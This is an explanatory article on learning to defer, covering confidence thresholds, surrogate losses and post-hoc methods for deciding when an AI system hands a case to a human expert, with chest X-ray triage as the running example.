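# Deferral to human judgment: how AI systems learn when a person should decide

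## What does it mean for a model to hand a decision to a person?

Deferral to human judgment is an arrangement in which an AI system decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. On online platforms, for example, software removes plainly prohibited posts and human moderators judge the ambiguous ones. Vendors now sell systems that do this for medical images, and developers of language-model agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) make a similar choice when they decide which steps need a person's approval. The idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers wanted machines for reading printed numerals to reject smudged digits instead of guessing. Later research also accounted for the person's performance, because handing over a case helps only if the person handles it well.

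ChestLink, which analyses chest X-rays of adults, is a working example of a program that hands some decisions to a person. According to Sectra's product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, it reports and signs off X-rays with no abnormal findings without a radiologist reading them. It sends every other X-ray to the radiologists' worklist, in order of priority and with the suspected findings marked on the image. ChestLink holds a European certificate for this autonomous use, as AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reported. The program is attractive because it can reduce radiologists' workload. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the United Kingdom's shortage of radiologists at 30% and estimate that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report.

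### Confidence, coverage and the cost of errors

For each X-ray, a model of this kind produces a prediction, "normal" or "abnormal", and a confidence, which is its estimated probability that the prediction is right. Confidence is calibrated when it matches frequencies, so that about 80% of the X-rays the model calls normal with 80% confidence turn out to be normal. But calibration alone does not make confidence useful for sorting cases. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of cases, and the coarsest grouping puts all cases together. If 80 of every 100 X-rays at a clinic are normal, a model that gives every patient an 80% chance of a normal X-ray is perfectly calibrated under that grouping, but its confidence does not help identify which patients a radiologist should see.

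Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself. Error cost is the harm done by a wrong decision, and it depends on the kind of error. If the model labels a healthy patient's X-ray "abnormal", the X-ray goes to a radiologist, which wastes time and, as Nash and colleagues warn, may bias the radiologist towards finding something. If the model labels a sick patient's X-ray "normal", the disease is missed.

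Both quantities appear in a trial at five hospital sites of the British National Health Service. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a different commercial model on 63,083 X-rays over twelve months, without letting its output affect care. The model classified 12,422 of them as normal, a coverage of 20%, and 94% of those classifications agreed with the radiologists' reports. Experts reviewed the disagreements, set aside 412 that came from faulty automatic labelling of the reports, and found 31 clinically significant misses. The trial's headline miss rate of 0.05% divides those 31 by all the X-rays. For a patient whose X-ray no radiologist will read, the relevant rate is 31 out of the 12,422 that the model would have decided alone, which is 0.25%, or one in 400.

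Even accuracy on the covered cases can mislead. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven studies with coverage between 15.0% and 99.8%. The study with the highest coverage tested a system on about a million Indian X-rays. By the review's reconstruction, the system missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal X-rays, but these were so rare that only 0.1% of the X-rays it labelled normal were abnormal. The study with the lowest coverage came from British hospitals, where 85% of the X-rays were abnormal. Its system missed 13 of 3,307 abnormal X-rays, yet 2.2% of those it labelled normal were abnormal. The first system therefore had an error rate about twenty times lower on the cases it decided, even though it missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Coverage and accuracy figures mean little without information about how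 common the condition is among the people tested.

### Four arrangements that look alike

Abstention is the broadest of the terms. A model abstains when it declines to answer, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, notes that the fallback may be manual review or another automatic procedure, such as a default ranking.

In selective prediction, the operator sets a confidence threshold and uses the model's output only above it. The measures of success are coverage, which is the share of cases above the threshold, and accuracy on those cases, so no expert is needed. Raising the threshold should increase accuracy and reduce coverage. Doku proves that this happens at every step only if no band of less confident cases is more accurate than the cases above it. That condition failed in a test on film ratings split by date. With a confidence score based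 on the number of past ratings, raising the threshold lowered accuracy as often as abstaining at random did, presumably because the plentiful old data described tastes that had since changed.

In learning to defer, either the model or a person must decide every case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a classifier that makes predictions and a deferral rule that chooses between the classifier and the expert. Designers train both on records of the expert's decisions, and they score the final decisions, whether the classifier or the expert made them. By this definition, ChestLink, as Sectra describes it, is selective prediction with a radiologist reading the X-rays it passes on, because nothing in the description depends on how well radiologists read those X-rays.

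Decision support leaves every case with the person and treats the model's output as advice. Nalisnick and colleagues call this by far the most popular way of combining people and models. The system decides only whether to show its output. Because advice can also make decisions worse, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, train a policy that shows the output only where they expect it to reduce the person's errors. On benchmark data, their policy beat both always showing the output and never showing it. The policy controls what information the person sees, but the person still makes every decision.

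### Chow's threshold rule

In December 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for machines that read numerals on cheques and other business documents (reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Chow assigned the largest loss to a misread character, a smaller loss to a rejected one, and the smallest to a correct reading. The best machine takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

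The rule follows in two lines. Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer c_w and a handover c_h, and let p be the model's chance of being right. Answering then costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while handing over costs c_h. Handing over is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_w > c_h, which is the same as p < 1 − c_h/c_w.

If an error causes four times the loss of a handover, the confidence threshold for answering is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. At 90% confidence, answering causes 0.4 times the loss of a handover on average, so the model should answer. At 60%, it causes 1.6 times the loss, so the model should hand the case to a person.

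With two possible answers, a random guess is right half the time, so Chow's rule hands over a decision only if the penalty for doing so is less than half the penalty for an error, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out. The rule doesn't need exact probabilities everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where the model answers at both 88% and 96%, so mistaking one for the other changes nothing. But errors near the threshold do matter, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* calls Chow's rule inappropriate when the confidence scores are inexact because they are estimated from data, as they are in nearly every trained model.

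Chow also solved a version for operators who cannot quantify how bad an error is. They fix the share of cases the machine may reject, and the machine minimises errors on the rest. The solution is again a threshold, set by that share. This version may suit a hospital better, since it probably knows how many X-rays its radiologists can read in a day better than it knows how to quantify the harm of a missed cancer.

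### What changes when the person can be wrong

Chow's c_h is the same for every case, and the formula has no term for what the person does next. That is harmless if the person is nearly always right. Otherwise the cost of a handover has to include the person's own mistakes. Let q be the person's chance of being right on this case. Handing over now costs c_h + (1 − q) × c_w, and it is the better choice only when

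q − p > c_h/c_w.

If an error is again counted as four times as bad as a handover, handing over is worthwhile only when the person is at least 25 percentage points more likely to be right than the model. Under Chow's rule, a model that is 70% sure hands the case over. That is the better choice if the radiologist is right on such cases 98% of the time, but if the figure is 85%, the model should answer. If a handover carries no penalty, the decision should go to whoever is more likely to be right, which Mozannar and Sontag prove is optimal when all errors count equally.

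Nalisnick and colleagues explain that a person can outperform a model that has extracted everything in its data, because the person may have information the model never receives. In an example from Nash and colleagues, a patient's X-ray looks normal, but the patient is a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss and may still need a CT scan.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, put the person's accuracy into the training objective and named the approach learning to defer. Their system loss adds up, over all cases,

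(1 − s) × (the model's loss) + s × (the person's loss),

where s is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it does not. Earlier methods had a fixed penalty in place of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives coincide when the person's loss is the same on every case, so the older approach is a special case of theirs. Their illustration is a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. A fixed penalty would send those cases to the doctor, even if the doctor were worse at them than the model. A doctor who knows some illness especially well should, conversely, receive more of those cases than the model's doubt alone would justify. (How to minimise such an objective is a problem of its own, which the next section takes up.)

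The experiments used two datasets, one to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend and the other to predict whether patients had other serious conditions. A second neural network, given one extra fact about each case, stood in for the decision-maker. Its error rate was 24% on the defendants and 16% on the patients, compared with 29% and 21% for the baseline model. The experiments also measured unfairness as the gap in false-positive and false-negative rates between black and non-black defendants, and between patients over and under 70.

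With this accurate decision-maker, learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the fixed penalty did. When the researchers gave the decision-maker a strong bias, the trained rule deferred at different rates for the two groups, which offset some of the bias. In another test, they flipped the decision-maker's answers with 30% probability for younger defendants and for male patients, making it less accurate overall than the model. The trained rule then sent the decision-maker fewer of the cases it handled poorly. The best combinations of model and decision-maker outperformed either one alone, which researchers call complementarity, without making results worse for the group with the lowest accuracy.

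These results are encouraging, but the conditions were rather favorable. No human took part. The extra fact about defendants was whether they had reoffended violently, which reveals the answer for everyone who had. The unreliable decision-maker's accuracy varied by age or sex, both of which were in the model's input, whereas a real doctor's weaknesses may not correspond to anything in the record.

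### Three reasons to hand a case over

A model following Chow's rule hands over a case because the model may be wrong, while one trained on the objective of Madras and colleagues does so because the person may do better. These reasons often coincide, but a blurred X-ray can be as hard for the radiologist to read as for the model. In that case the model has good reason to be uncertain, but handing over the case gains nothing, whereas taking a second X-ray might help.

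A decision can also belong to a person regardless of whether the person or the model is more accurate. British rules on medical radiation require a human operator to be the final signatory of each report, so Nash and colleagues conclude that British law currently prohibits autonomous reporting. A model that performed as well as the one Storey and colleagues tested could move probably normal X-rays to the back of the queue, but a person would still have to report them. Data-protection law also lets people opt out of decisions that software makes alone if the effects on them are significant, so one patient's X-ray may need a radiologist when another patient's identical X-ray does not. Public opinion also leans towards keeping a person involved. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

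A deferral rule can't learn this third reason from any amount of accuracy data, because records of right and wrong answers don't include it, so someone has to add it as a constraint. Better models don't directly weaken it either, though some legal requirements of this kind may rest on doubts about accuracy. Nash and colleagues want the interested parties to work out what safety thresholds would justify amending the British requirement. Other decisions seem to belong to people for different reasons. Ranking patients for a scarce treatment depends partly on what people value, and where they disagree about that, there may be no correct answer from which to calculate p or q.

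## How is a model trained to judge who should decide?

Learning to defer has to estimate p and q, the chances that the model and the person are right on a given case, because neither can be looked up. For each past X-ray, a hospital can supply the image, the correct diagnosis and the radiologist's answer. One such record shows only whether the radiologist was right that time. The deferral rule depends on how often radiologists are right on similar X-rays, and learning to defer estimates this rate from many records. The correct diagnosis has to come from a better source than the radiologist's own answer. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) suggests using a consensus of three or more radiologists and taking the expert's answer from a colleague who took no part in it.

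### The system loss and the best rule

Suppose that all errors are equally bad and that a handover costs nothing in itself. The system loss is then the share of cases that end in a wrong decision:

system loss = average of (1 − s) × [model wrong] + s × [expert wrong].

As before, s is 1 for a deferred case and 0 for one the model keeps. Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The formula is the objective of Madras and colleagues with error counts as the two losses.

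The best rule follows from considering one kind of case at a time. Take all the X-rays that look alike to the model, and suppose that 70% of them are normal and 30% abnormal. If the model keeps them, it can do no better than call them all normal, and it is wrong on 30%. If it defers them to a radiologist who is right on 80% of such X-rays, the system is wrong on only 20%. This is the rule for fallible experts with the cost of a handover set to zero. With p as the highest class probability, the system should defer when

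q ≥ p.

By the same argument, the best classifier predicts the most likely class for every case, including those that go to the expert, just as it would if there were no expert.

Designers train the neural network to minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum should lie in the same place as the minimum of the system loss. They cannot minimise the system loss directly because training adjusts the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A small step usually changes none of the decisions, so the error count stays flat until a decision flips and then jumps, which doesn't show which direction lowers the loss.

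### Deferral as an extra class

The surrogate loss of Mozannar and Sontag treats "defer" as one more class. A network that distinguishes normal from abnormal X-rays would have two scores, and theirs has a third. A softmax function turns the scores into positive outputs that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. The system then takes the action with the largest output. For a training case whose correct class is y, the loss is

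−log(output for y) − [expert right] × log(output for "defer").

The negative logarithm is zero when an output is 1 and grows without limit as the output approaches 0. Minimising the first term therefore raises the output for the correct class, as in an ordinary classifier. The second term applies only if the expert was right, and minimising it raises the output for "defer". Since the outputs must add up to 1, raising one lowers the others.

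To see where this competition ends, return to the X-rays that are normal 70% of the time and that the radiologist reads correctly 80% of the time. The average loss over many of them is

−(0.7 × log(normal) + 0.3 × log(abnormal) + 0.8 × log(defer)).

A sum of this form is smallest when the outputs are proportional to their weights. The weights add up to 1.8, so the ideal outputs are 0.7/1.8 = 0.389 for "normal", 0.3/1.8 = 0.167 for "abnormal" and 0.8/1.8 = 0.444 for "defer". The largest is "defer", so the case goes to the radiologist, which is correct because 0.8 exceeds 0.7.

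Suppose that 55% of a set of blurred X-rays are normal and that the radiologist reads only half of the set correctly. The ideal outputs are 0.367 for normal, 0.300 for abnormal and 0.333 for deferring, so the model keeps these cases despite its low confidence. Chow's rule with a threshold of 75% would send them to the radiologist, and accuracy on them would fall from 55% to 50%.

Each ideal output is a probability divided by 1 + q, and dividing by the same number never changes which one is largest. The surrogate's minimum therefore always gives the same decisions as the best rule. This makes the surrogate loss consistent, which means that any function that minimises it, out of all possible functions, also minimises the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the earlier loss of Madras and colleagues is not consistent, and they saw it fail in their experiments. The classifier's part of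 that loss fell towards zero during training while the expert's part stayed constant, so the system learned never to defer.

Those experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. The main alternative, usually called comparing confidences, trains a classifier alone, trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and gives each case to whichever has the higher estimated chance of being right. The softmax loss beat it by one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training photographs, the gap was almost eight points, 70.1% against 62.3%. Mozannar and Sontag deliberately limited the classifier to 90.5% accuracy, where a tuned version reaches 96.2%, so the figures are useful for comparing methods but a poor guide to what a modern system could achieve.

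Another experiment used real people's answers, from a version of the dataset called CIFAR-10H. The average annotator was right 95.2% of the time, the softmax system 96.3%, and the system that compares confidences 95.1%. But the softmax system handed 48% of the photographs to a person, while the other system handed over only 21%. A hospital might well decide that 1.2 points of accuracy don't justify more than doubling its radiologists' share of the work.

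### Deferral scores that are not probabilities

The ideal outputs also reveal the expert's accuracy. Dividing the "defer" output by everything else gives 0.444/0.556 = 0.8, the radiologist's true rate. In general,

q = (output for "defer") / (1 − output for "defer").

If an expert is always right, the ideal output is exactly 0.5. A higher output cannot be a valid estimate, because 0.6 would mean that the expert is right 0.6/0.4 = 150% of the time, but the softmax function still allows it. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10 with an expert who was right 75% of the time on half the classes and 20% on the others. For 39.4% of the test photographs, the network's output implied an expert accuracy above 100%.

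The decisions can still be right, since they depend only on which output is largest. But a designer who wants to penalize handovers needs to know by how much q exceeds p, and a hospital that wants to report the risk of error on deferred cases needs q itself. After estimates above 100% were capped at 100%, estimated and actual accuracy still differed by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class and one for whether the expert will be right. Each has its own output between 0 and 1, so the ideal outputs for the first set of X-rays would be 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. They proved that this one-vs-all loss is consistent too, and it reduced the calibration gap to 3.0 points. On hate speech, galaxy photographs and skin lesions, its accuracy was similar to or better than that of the softmax loss. The drawback is that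 the class outputs no longer have to add up to 1, and Verma and Nalisnick warn that the method may work less well when data are scarce or some classes are much rarer than others.

In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) traced this result to the way the original loss treats "defer" as interchangeable with the diagnoses, rather than to softmax, which had seemed to be at fault. Diagnoses exclude one another, so their probabilities must add up to 1, but the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 whatever those probabilities are. Cao and colleagues proved that any loss in this family with the same symmetry produces estimates of expert accuracy with no upper limit.

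Their repair applies the softmax to the diagnoses alone and computes the "defer" output separately. Write e for the exponential of a score. The output is then

e(defer) / (e(defer) + the sum of e over all diagnoses except the likeliest).

If the exponentials are 0.7 for "normal", 0.3 for "abnormal" and 1.2 for "defer", the diagnoses keep their probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the "defer" output is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. The denominator leaves out the most likely diagnosis so that the "defer" output equals the highest class probability exactly when the two scores tie. Comparing scores therefore always leads to the same decision as comparing probabilities.

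The repair's largest practical effect was to reduce handovers. In one test on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the simulated expert was right 94% of the time on 60 of the classes. The original system handed over 60% of the photographs and the repaired one only 15%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 18.7% with the original softmax loss to 19.3% with the repaired one. On ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs that people had labelled, the repaired loss did better on every measure. Its error rate was 12.6%, compared with 15.1% for the original and 14.2% for one-vs-all, and its calibration gap was 8.1 points, compared with 22.9 and 11.6.

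### When handovers have a price

Handing a decision to a person takes up their time. A designer can account for this by adding a fixed penalty, c₀, to the loss from the expert's errors. If an error has a penalty of 1, c₀ equals the ratio c_h/c_w in the rule for fallible experts. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that both the softmax and the one-vs-all loss train the classifier badly when c₀ is above zero.

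The cause lies in how the losses accommodate the cost. To keep every weight in the formula from going negative, the extended softmax loss adds c₀ to the weight of every class, whether correct or not. Suppose there are 100 classes and c₀ is 0.1, and take a photograph whose class is certain but which the expert gets wrong. Without the cost, the ideal output is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With it, the ideal outputs are (1 + 0.1)/(1 + 100 × 0.1) = 0.10 for the correct class and 0.1/11 = 0.009 for each of the others. The correct class still comes first, so the loss is still consistent. But the margin has shrunk from 1 to 0.09, and a network that learns from limited data can easily put a wrong class on top. In a test on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell even on the photographs used for training as c₀ rose. (Mozannar and Sontag's own formula is a little tighter and has this problem only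 on cases that the expert gets wrong.)

Narasimhan and colleagues therefore train with c₀ set to zero and add the cost afterwards. In their simpler method, the network estimates p and q, and the system defers when q − p is at least c₀. This is the same cost rule as before, applied to estimates, and an operator can change c₀ without retraining. The other method freezes the classifier and trains only the "defer" score, using records of how the classifier and the expert did on each case. It does not need a good estimate of p.

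In tests on photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the larger ImageNet collection, both methods beat the joint losses at most rates of deferral, and the gains were clearest when few cases went to the expert. When the penalty for deferring was high, the joint losses did worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. On these photographs, adjusting the threshold worked slightly better than training a new score, but it did worse on an artificial problem where a linear model could not estimate p well. None of the tests involved a person, and in the photograph tests the "expert" was another neural network trained on a subset of the classes.

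### What a limited model can learn

Consistency concerns the best of all possible functions, given unlimited data. In practice, training stops short of the minimum loss, and the designer has usually restricted the model to some family, such as linear classifiers. Cao and colleagues address the first problem by proving that the system's excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate loss. If training ends 0.005 above the minimum surrogate loss, the system's error rate is within √0.01, or 10 percentage points, of the best possible. This bound is reassuring in theory but too loose to certify a medical device. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) derives similar bounds that hold within a chosen family of models, which is closer to what designers need.

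Restricting the family can make the problem very hard. Mozannar and colleagues studied linear models, where one straight boundary separates the cases to defer from the cases to keep and another separates the two classes. They assumed that a perfect pair of boundaries exists, so that the model and the human together make no mistakes. When a perfect boundary exists for an ordinary linear classifier, a standard method, linear programming, finds it quickly. But they proved that no efficient algorithm for finding a pair of boundaries can guarantee an error rate even slightly below 50% unless NP = RP, which would give fast randomised algorithms for a vast range of problems thought to have none.

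The proof uses a human who always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only where the deferral rule gives the case to the classifier and the classifier answers "yes". This region is the overlap of two half-spaces. Finding such a region from examples was already known to be hard, so finding the pair of boundaries must be hard too.

A result of this kind concerns the worst case, so moderately sized problems can still be solvable. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program, whose yes-or-no variables record whether the system defers each training case and whether the classifier gets it wrong. Commercial software can search for the classifier and deferral rule that together make the fewest errors on the training data. The designer can also add constraints, such as a cap on the share of deferred cases or equal error rates for two groups of patients. On an artificial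 problem with 1,000 training cases and a lowest possible error rate of 7.5%, this program reached an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method.

For larger problems they proposed a new surrogate loss:

−2 × log(output for y + [expert right] × output for "defer").

Unlike the loss of Mozannar and Sontag, the new loss puts the two outputs inside one logarithm. When the expert gets a case right, the best outputs under the older loss are 0.5 for the correct class and 0.5 for "defer", so the classifier has to learn the case even though the expert can handle it. For such a case, the new loss depends only on the sum of these two outputs, so a "defer" output of 1 is as good as any other split. A small model can then use its limited capacity on the cases where the expert is weak.

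Mozannar and colleagues proved that if a perfect pair exists within the family, minimising this loss finds a pair with no errors, a property they call realizable consistency. On the problem with the 7.5% floor, where no perfect pair exists, the new loss reached an error rate of 17.8%, between the rates of the exact program and the older methods. They could not establish whether the loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense, and in 2023 they listed finding a loss with both properties as an open problem. Realizable consistency alone does not guarantee good results. The loss of Madras and colleagues has this property and reached 99.2% accuracy on artificial data with a perfect pair, but only 55.0% on CIFAR-10 photographs with a simulated expert.

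The benchmark in the same paper compared these methods on the same data. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, in percent, for six of the benchmark's twelve tasks. "Plain threshold" means the system defers whenever the classifier's confidence is low.

| Task | Softmax loss | One-vs-all loss | Realizable-consistent loss | Comparing confidences | Plain threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
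| Artificial data with a perfect pair | 89.1 | 91.8 | 97.9 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Hate speech | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-16H, strongest distortion | 70.7 | 73.2 | 75.5 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

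The new loss clearly outperforms the other methods on the artificial data, which Mozannar and colleagues designed to have the property the loss exploits. On most of the other tasks in the table, the best and worst methods are within two points of each other. The plain threshold had the highest accuracy on four of the nine tasks with real human answers, although it does not predict where the person will be right. Three of those four used ImageNet-16H, which has only about 1,200 photographs, probably too few for a model to learn much about where the annotators go wrong.

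### Training together or in stages

The softmax, one-vs-all and realizable-consistent losses train the classifier and the deferral rule together. The method of comparing confidences trains the classifier first and then the deferral rule. In principle, training them in stages works just as well, because the best classifier is the same with or without an expert. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the best classifier and that there is enough data to find it.

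Mozannar and Sontag describe a case where the assumption fails. The patients fall into two groups, and the expert makes no errors on the larger one. A straight boundary can separate the two diagnoses in the smaller group but not in the larger. A linear classifier trained on all the patients fits neither group well. If the designer trains it together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group well without having to be accurate on the larger one, which the expert will handle.

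They simulated 200 similar datasets, and joint training beat comparing confidences by 6.4 points on average. But it did so only when they removed the classifier's term from the loss on every case the expert got right, which makes the loss inconsistent. The consistent loss, though theoretically sound, did no better than staged training, so it was the wrong choice for a limited model. The realizable-consistent loss later addressed this weakness.

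A jointly trained classifier may perform poorly on the cases it leaves to the expert, which becomes a problem if the expert is unavailable. Mozannar and colleagues suggest mixing in some ordinary classifier training, but this gives up the guarantee. Joint training also requires retraining the classifier whenever the designer wants a new deferral rule, which can be prohibitively expensive for large pretrained models.

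To avoid that expense, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, leave the model fixed and learn only the deferral rule. They imagine reweighting the data so that cases the model handles well become more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the real data. They do the same for the expert. A case should go to the expert if it is relatively more common in the expert's version of the data than in the model's.

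In the simplest form of this method, a case's weight is proportional to exp(−expected loss/γ), where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing the model's weight by the expert's gives

exp((expert's expected loss − model's expected loss)/γ),

up to a constant. The ratio depends only on the difference between the two expected losses, so deferring when it falls below a threshold reproduces the best rule. Soen and colleagues mostly use a variant that averages exp(−loss/γ) over the possible correct answers, because it is easier to compute. It gives more weight to the answers on which the expert does well, so the system tends to defer when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. An operator can change the share of deferred cases by moving the threshold, without retraining. In their experiments the method was competitive with earlier ones and held up better when they corrupted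 the data in various ways. They do not report a large gain in accuracy, so the main advantages are robustness and convenience.

Mozannar and colleagues recommend starting with confidence comparison, since it is simple and often works well. They recommend the exact program when data are limited and a linear model is suitable, and their own loss more broadly, especially when the model has to be small. The case for staged training seems strong for a large pretrained model, because such a model is flexible enough to benefit less from joint training and takes the most computation to retrain.

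Neither approach ensures that the combined system is fair. In a hate-speech experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. This gap in false-positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. Combining the two by comparing their confidences raised the gap to 0.449, about twice the classifier's, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. Designers who care about such gaps have to measure them for the whole system. Of the methods described here, only the exact program can limit them directly.

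### When a confidence threshold is enough

All of these methods require records of the expert's answers, which are expensive to collect. A plain confidence threshold doesn't require these records, but under Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem, it works reliably only if no band of less confident cases is more accurate than the cases above it. This is because accuracy above a low threshold is a weighted average of accuracy above a higher threshold and accuracy in the band between them. If the band is more accurate, raising the threshold excludes those cases and lowers accuracy.

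Before deployment, an operator can check whether accuracy rises with confidence by sorting past cases into bands of confidence and comparing their accuracy. Doku did so with 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records, where the model assigned each stay to one of twelve care pathways. Accuracy rose across the five bands, from 23% in the least confident to 36%, 65%, 86% and then 94% in the most confident. This alone does not show that the threshold was useful, because more than half of the stays were in the lowest band. A threshold of 0.8 gave 93% accuracy on just 3% of the stays, leaving the other 97% for people to review.

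In Doku's account, whether the condition holds depends on why the model is uncertain. If the model has seen too little data about a kind of case, a count of past observations is a good guide to confidence. With film ratings from new users, the typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as the system abstained on up to a quarter of the predictions. The same count failed as a guide on the ratings split by date. There, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 stars when the system abstained on 10% of predictions, but rose to 1.035 as it abstained more, which was higher than with no abstention.

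Updating the thresholds on recent ratings did not help, because the scores ranked the cases in the wrong order and moving a threshold does not change that order. Doku got a better measure of uncertainty by training five copies of the model from different random starting points and measuring how much they disagreed. The error then fell from 1.024 to 1.001 stars, with only one small reversal. The evidence for failure when conditions change comes mainly from this one dataset, and all of the tests used past records, so no one has yet tried the diagnostic in a live system.

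The theorem covers only the cases the model keeps, but deferral also depends on how accurate the person is on the rest. A threshold that passes Doku's check can still make the whole system less accurate than the model alone. Suppose the model is right on 90% of one half of the cases and 60% of the other half, and its confidence matches these rates exactly. The expert is right on 99% of the first half but only 50% of the second. If the model decides every case, accuracy is 75%. A threshold that hands over the half where the model is less confident lowers accuracy to 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. Handing over the other half instead would raise it to 79.5%.

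A plain threshold is enough when confidence ranks the cases correctly and the expert is about equally good at all of them. The system should defer when the expert's chance of being right, q, is at least as high as the model's, p. If q is the same for every case, this rule is a threshold on p. The experiments of Narasimhan and colleagues fit this reasoning. Chow's threshold came close to their own methods when the expert was a larger network trained on every class and accurate on nearly all of them. It did much worse at high rates of deferral when the expert knew only some of the classes, because the system was sending cases where the expert could do little better than guess.

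## What must a system know about the person it hands over to?

Any collection of correctly diagnosed cases helps to estimate p, the model's chance of being right, but estimating q, the person's chance, requires records of that person's own answers. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that wants a system for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays. Its radiologists have their own strengths and weaknesses, and the hospital can hardly ask each of them to read an entire training set.

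### When the expert has answered only a few cases

Suppose the hospital has 50,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and one radiologist has read 500 of them. Joint training of the classifier and the deferral rule can use only those 500, because its loss is computed from the radiologist's answer on every case. Staged training can fit the classifier to all 50,000 and use the 500 for the deferral rule. Charusaie and colleagues proved that this gives a tighter bound on the system's error if the model family contains the best possible classifier. But it doesn't much reduce the number of expert answers needed. With either method, halving the margin by which the system may fall short of the best takes slightly more than four times as many answers.

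If the family of classifiers is too simple to contain the best one, the error rate of staged training can in the worst case exceed that of joint training by at least 1/(d + 1). Here d is the family's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that it can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with nine inputs has a d of 10, so the worst-case gap is at least nine percentage points. For a large neural network, this minimum is close to zero. Charusaie and colleagues also designed a procedure that chooses which cases to show the expert, so that a few questions are enough to find where the expert makes mistakes.

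Another option is to predict the missing answers, as Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen did in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025). Their network receives a few images with the correct label and the expert's label, and predicts whether the expert will be right on a new image. It also learns from images the expert never labelled. If it is at least 95% confident in its prediction for a lightly altered copy of an image, it is trained to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy. The network then fills in an expert answer for every image, using the correct class where it predicts that the expert is right and a random wrong class elsewhere. An ordinary deferral system trains on these invented answers.

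The test used ten simulated experts, each perfect on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and always wrong on the other two. With 100 real labels per expert, the system reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and 82.0% for the average expert. A simpler version that ignored the differences between experts reached 85.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on modelling each expert separately.

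The method did badly with weak experts. When each expert knew only two classes, every version of the system was less accurate than the classifier alone, by 0.9 to 12.3 points. A good deferral rule should never do worse than the classifier, because it can always let the classifier decide every case. Ramgolam and colleagues also warn that the few real labels must be clean, meaning that the expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on similar images. A radiologist who catches one faint nodule but misses a similar one would break this condition.

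### Choosing among several experts

With several radiologists, the best rule is for the system to keep a case if p is higher than every radiologist's q, and otherwise to give it to the radiologist with the highest q. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) give the network one "defer" output for each expert and prove that the softmax and one-vs-all losses both remain consistent.

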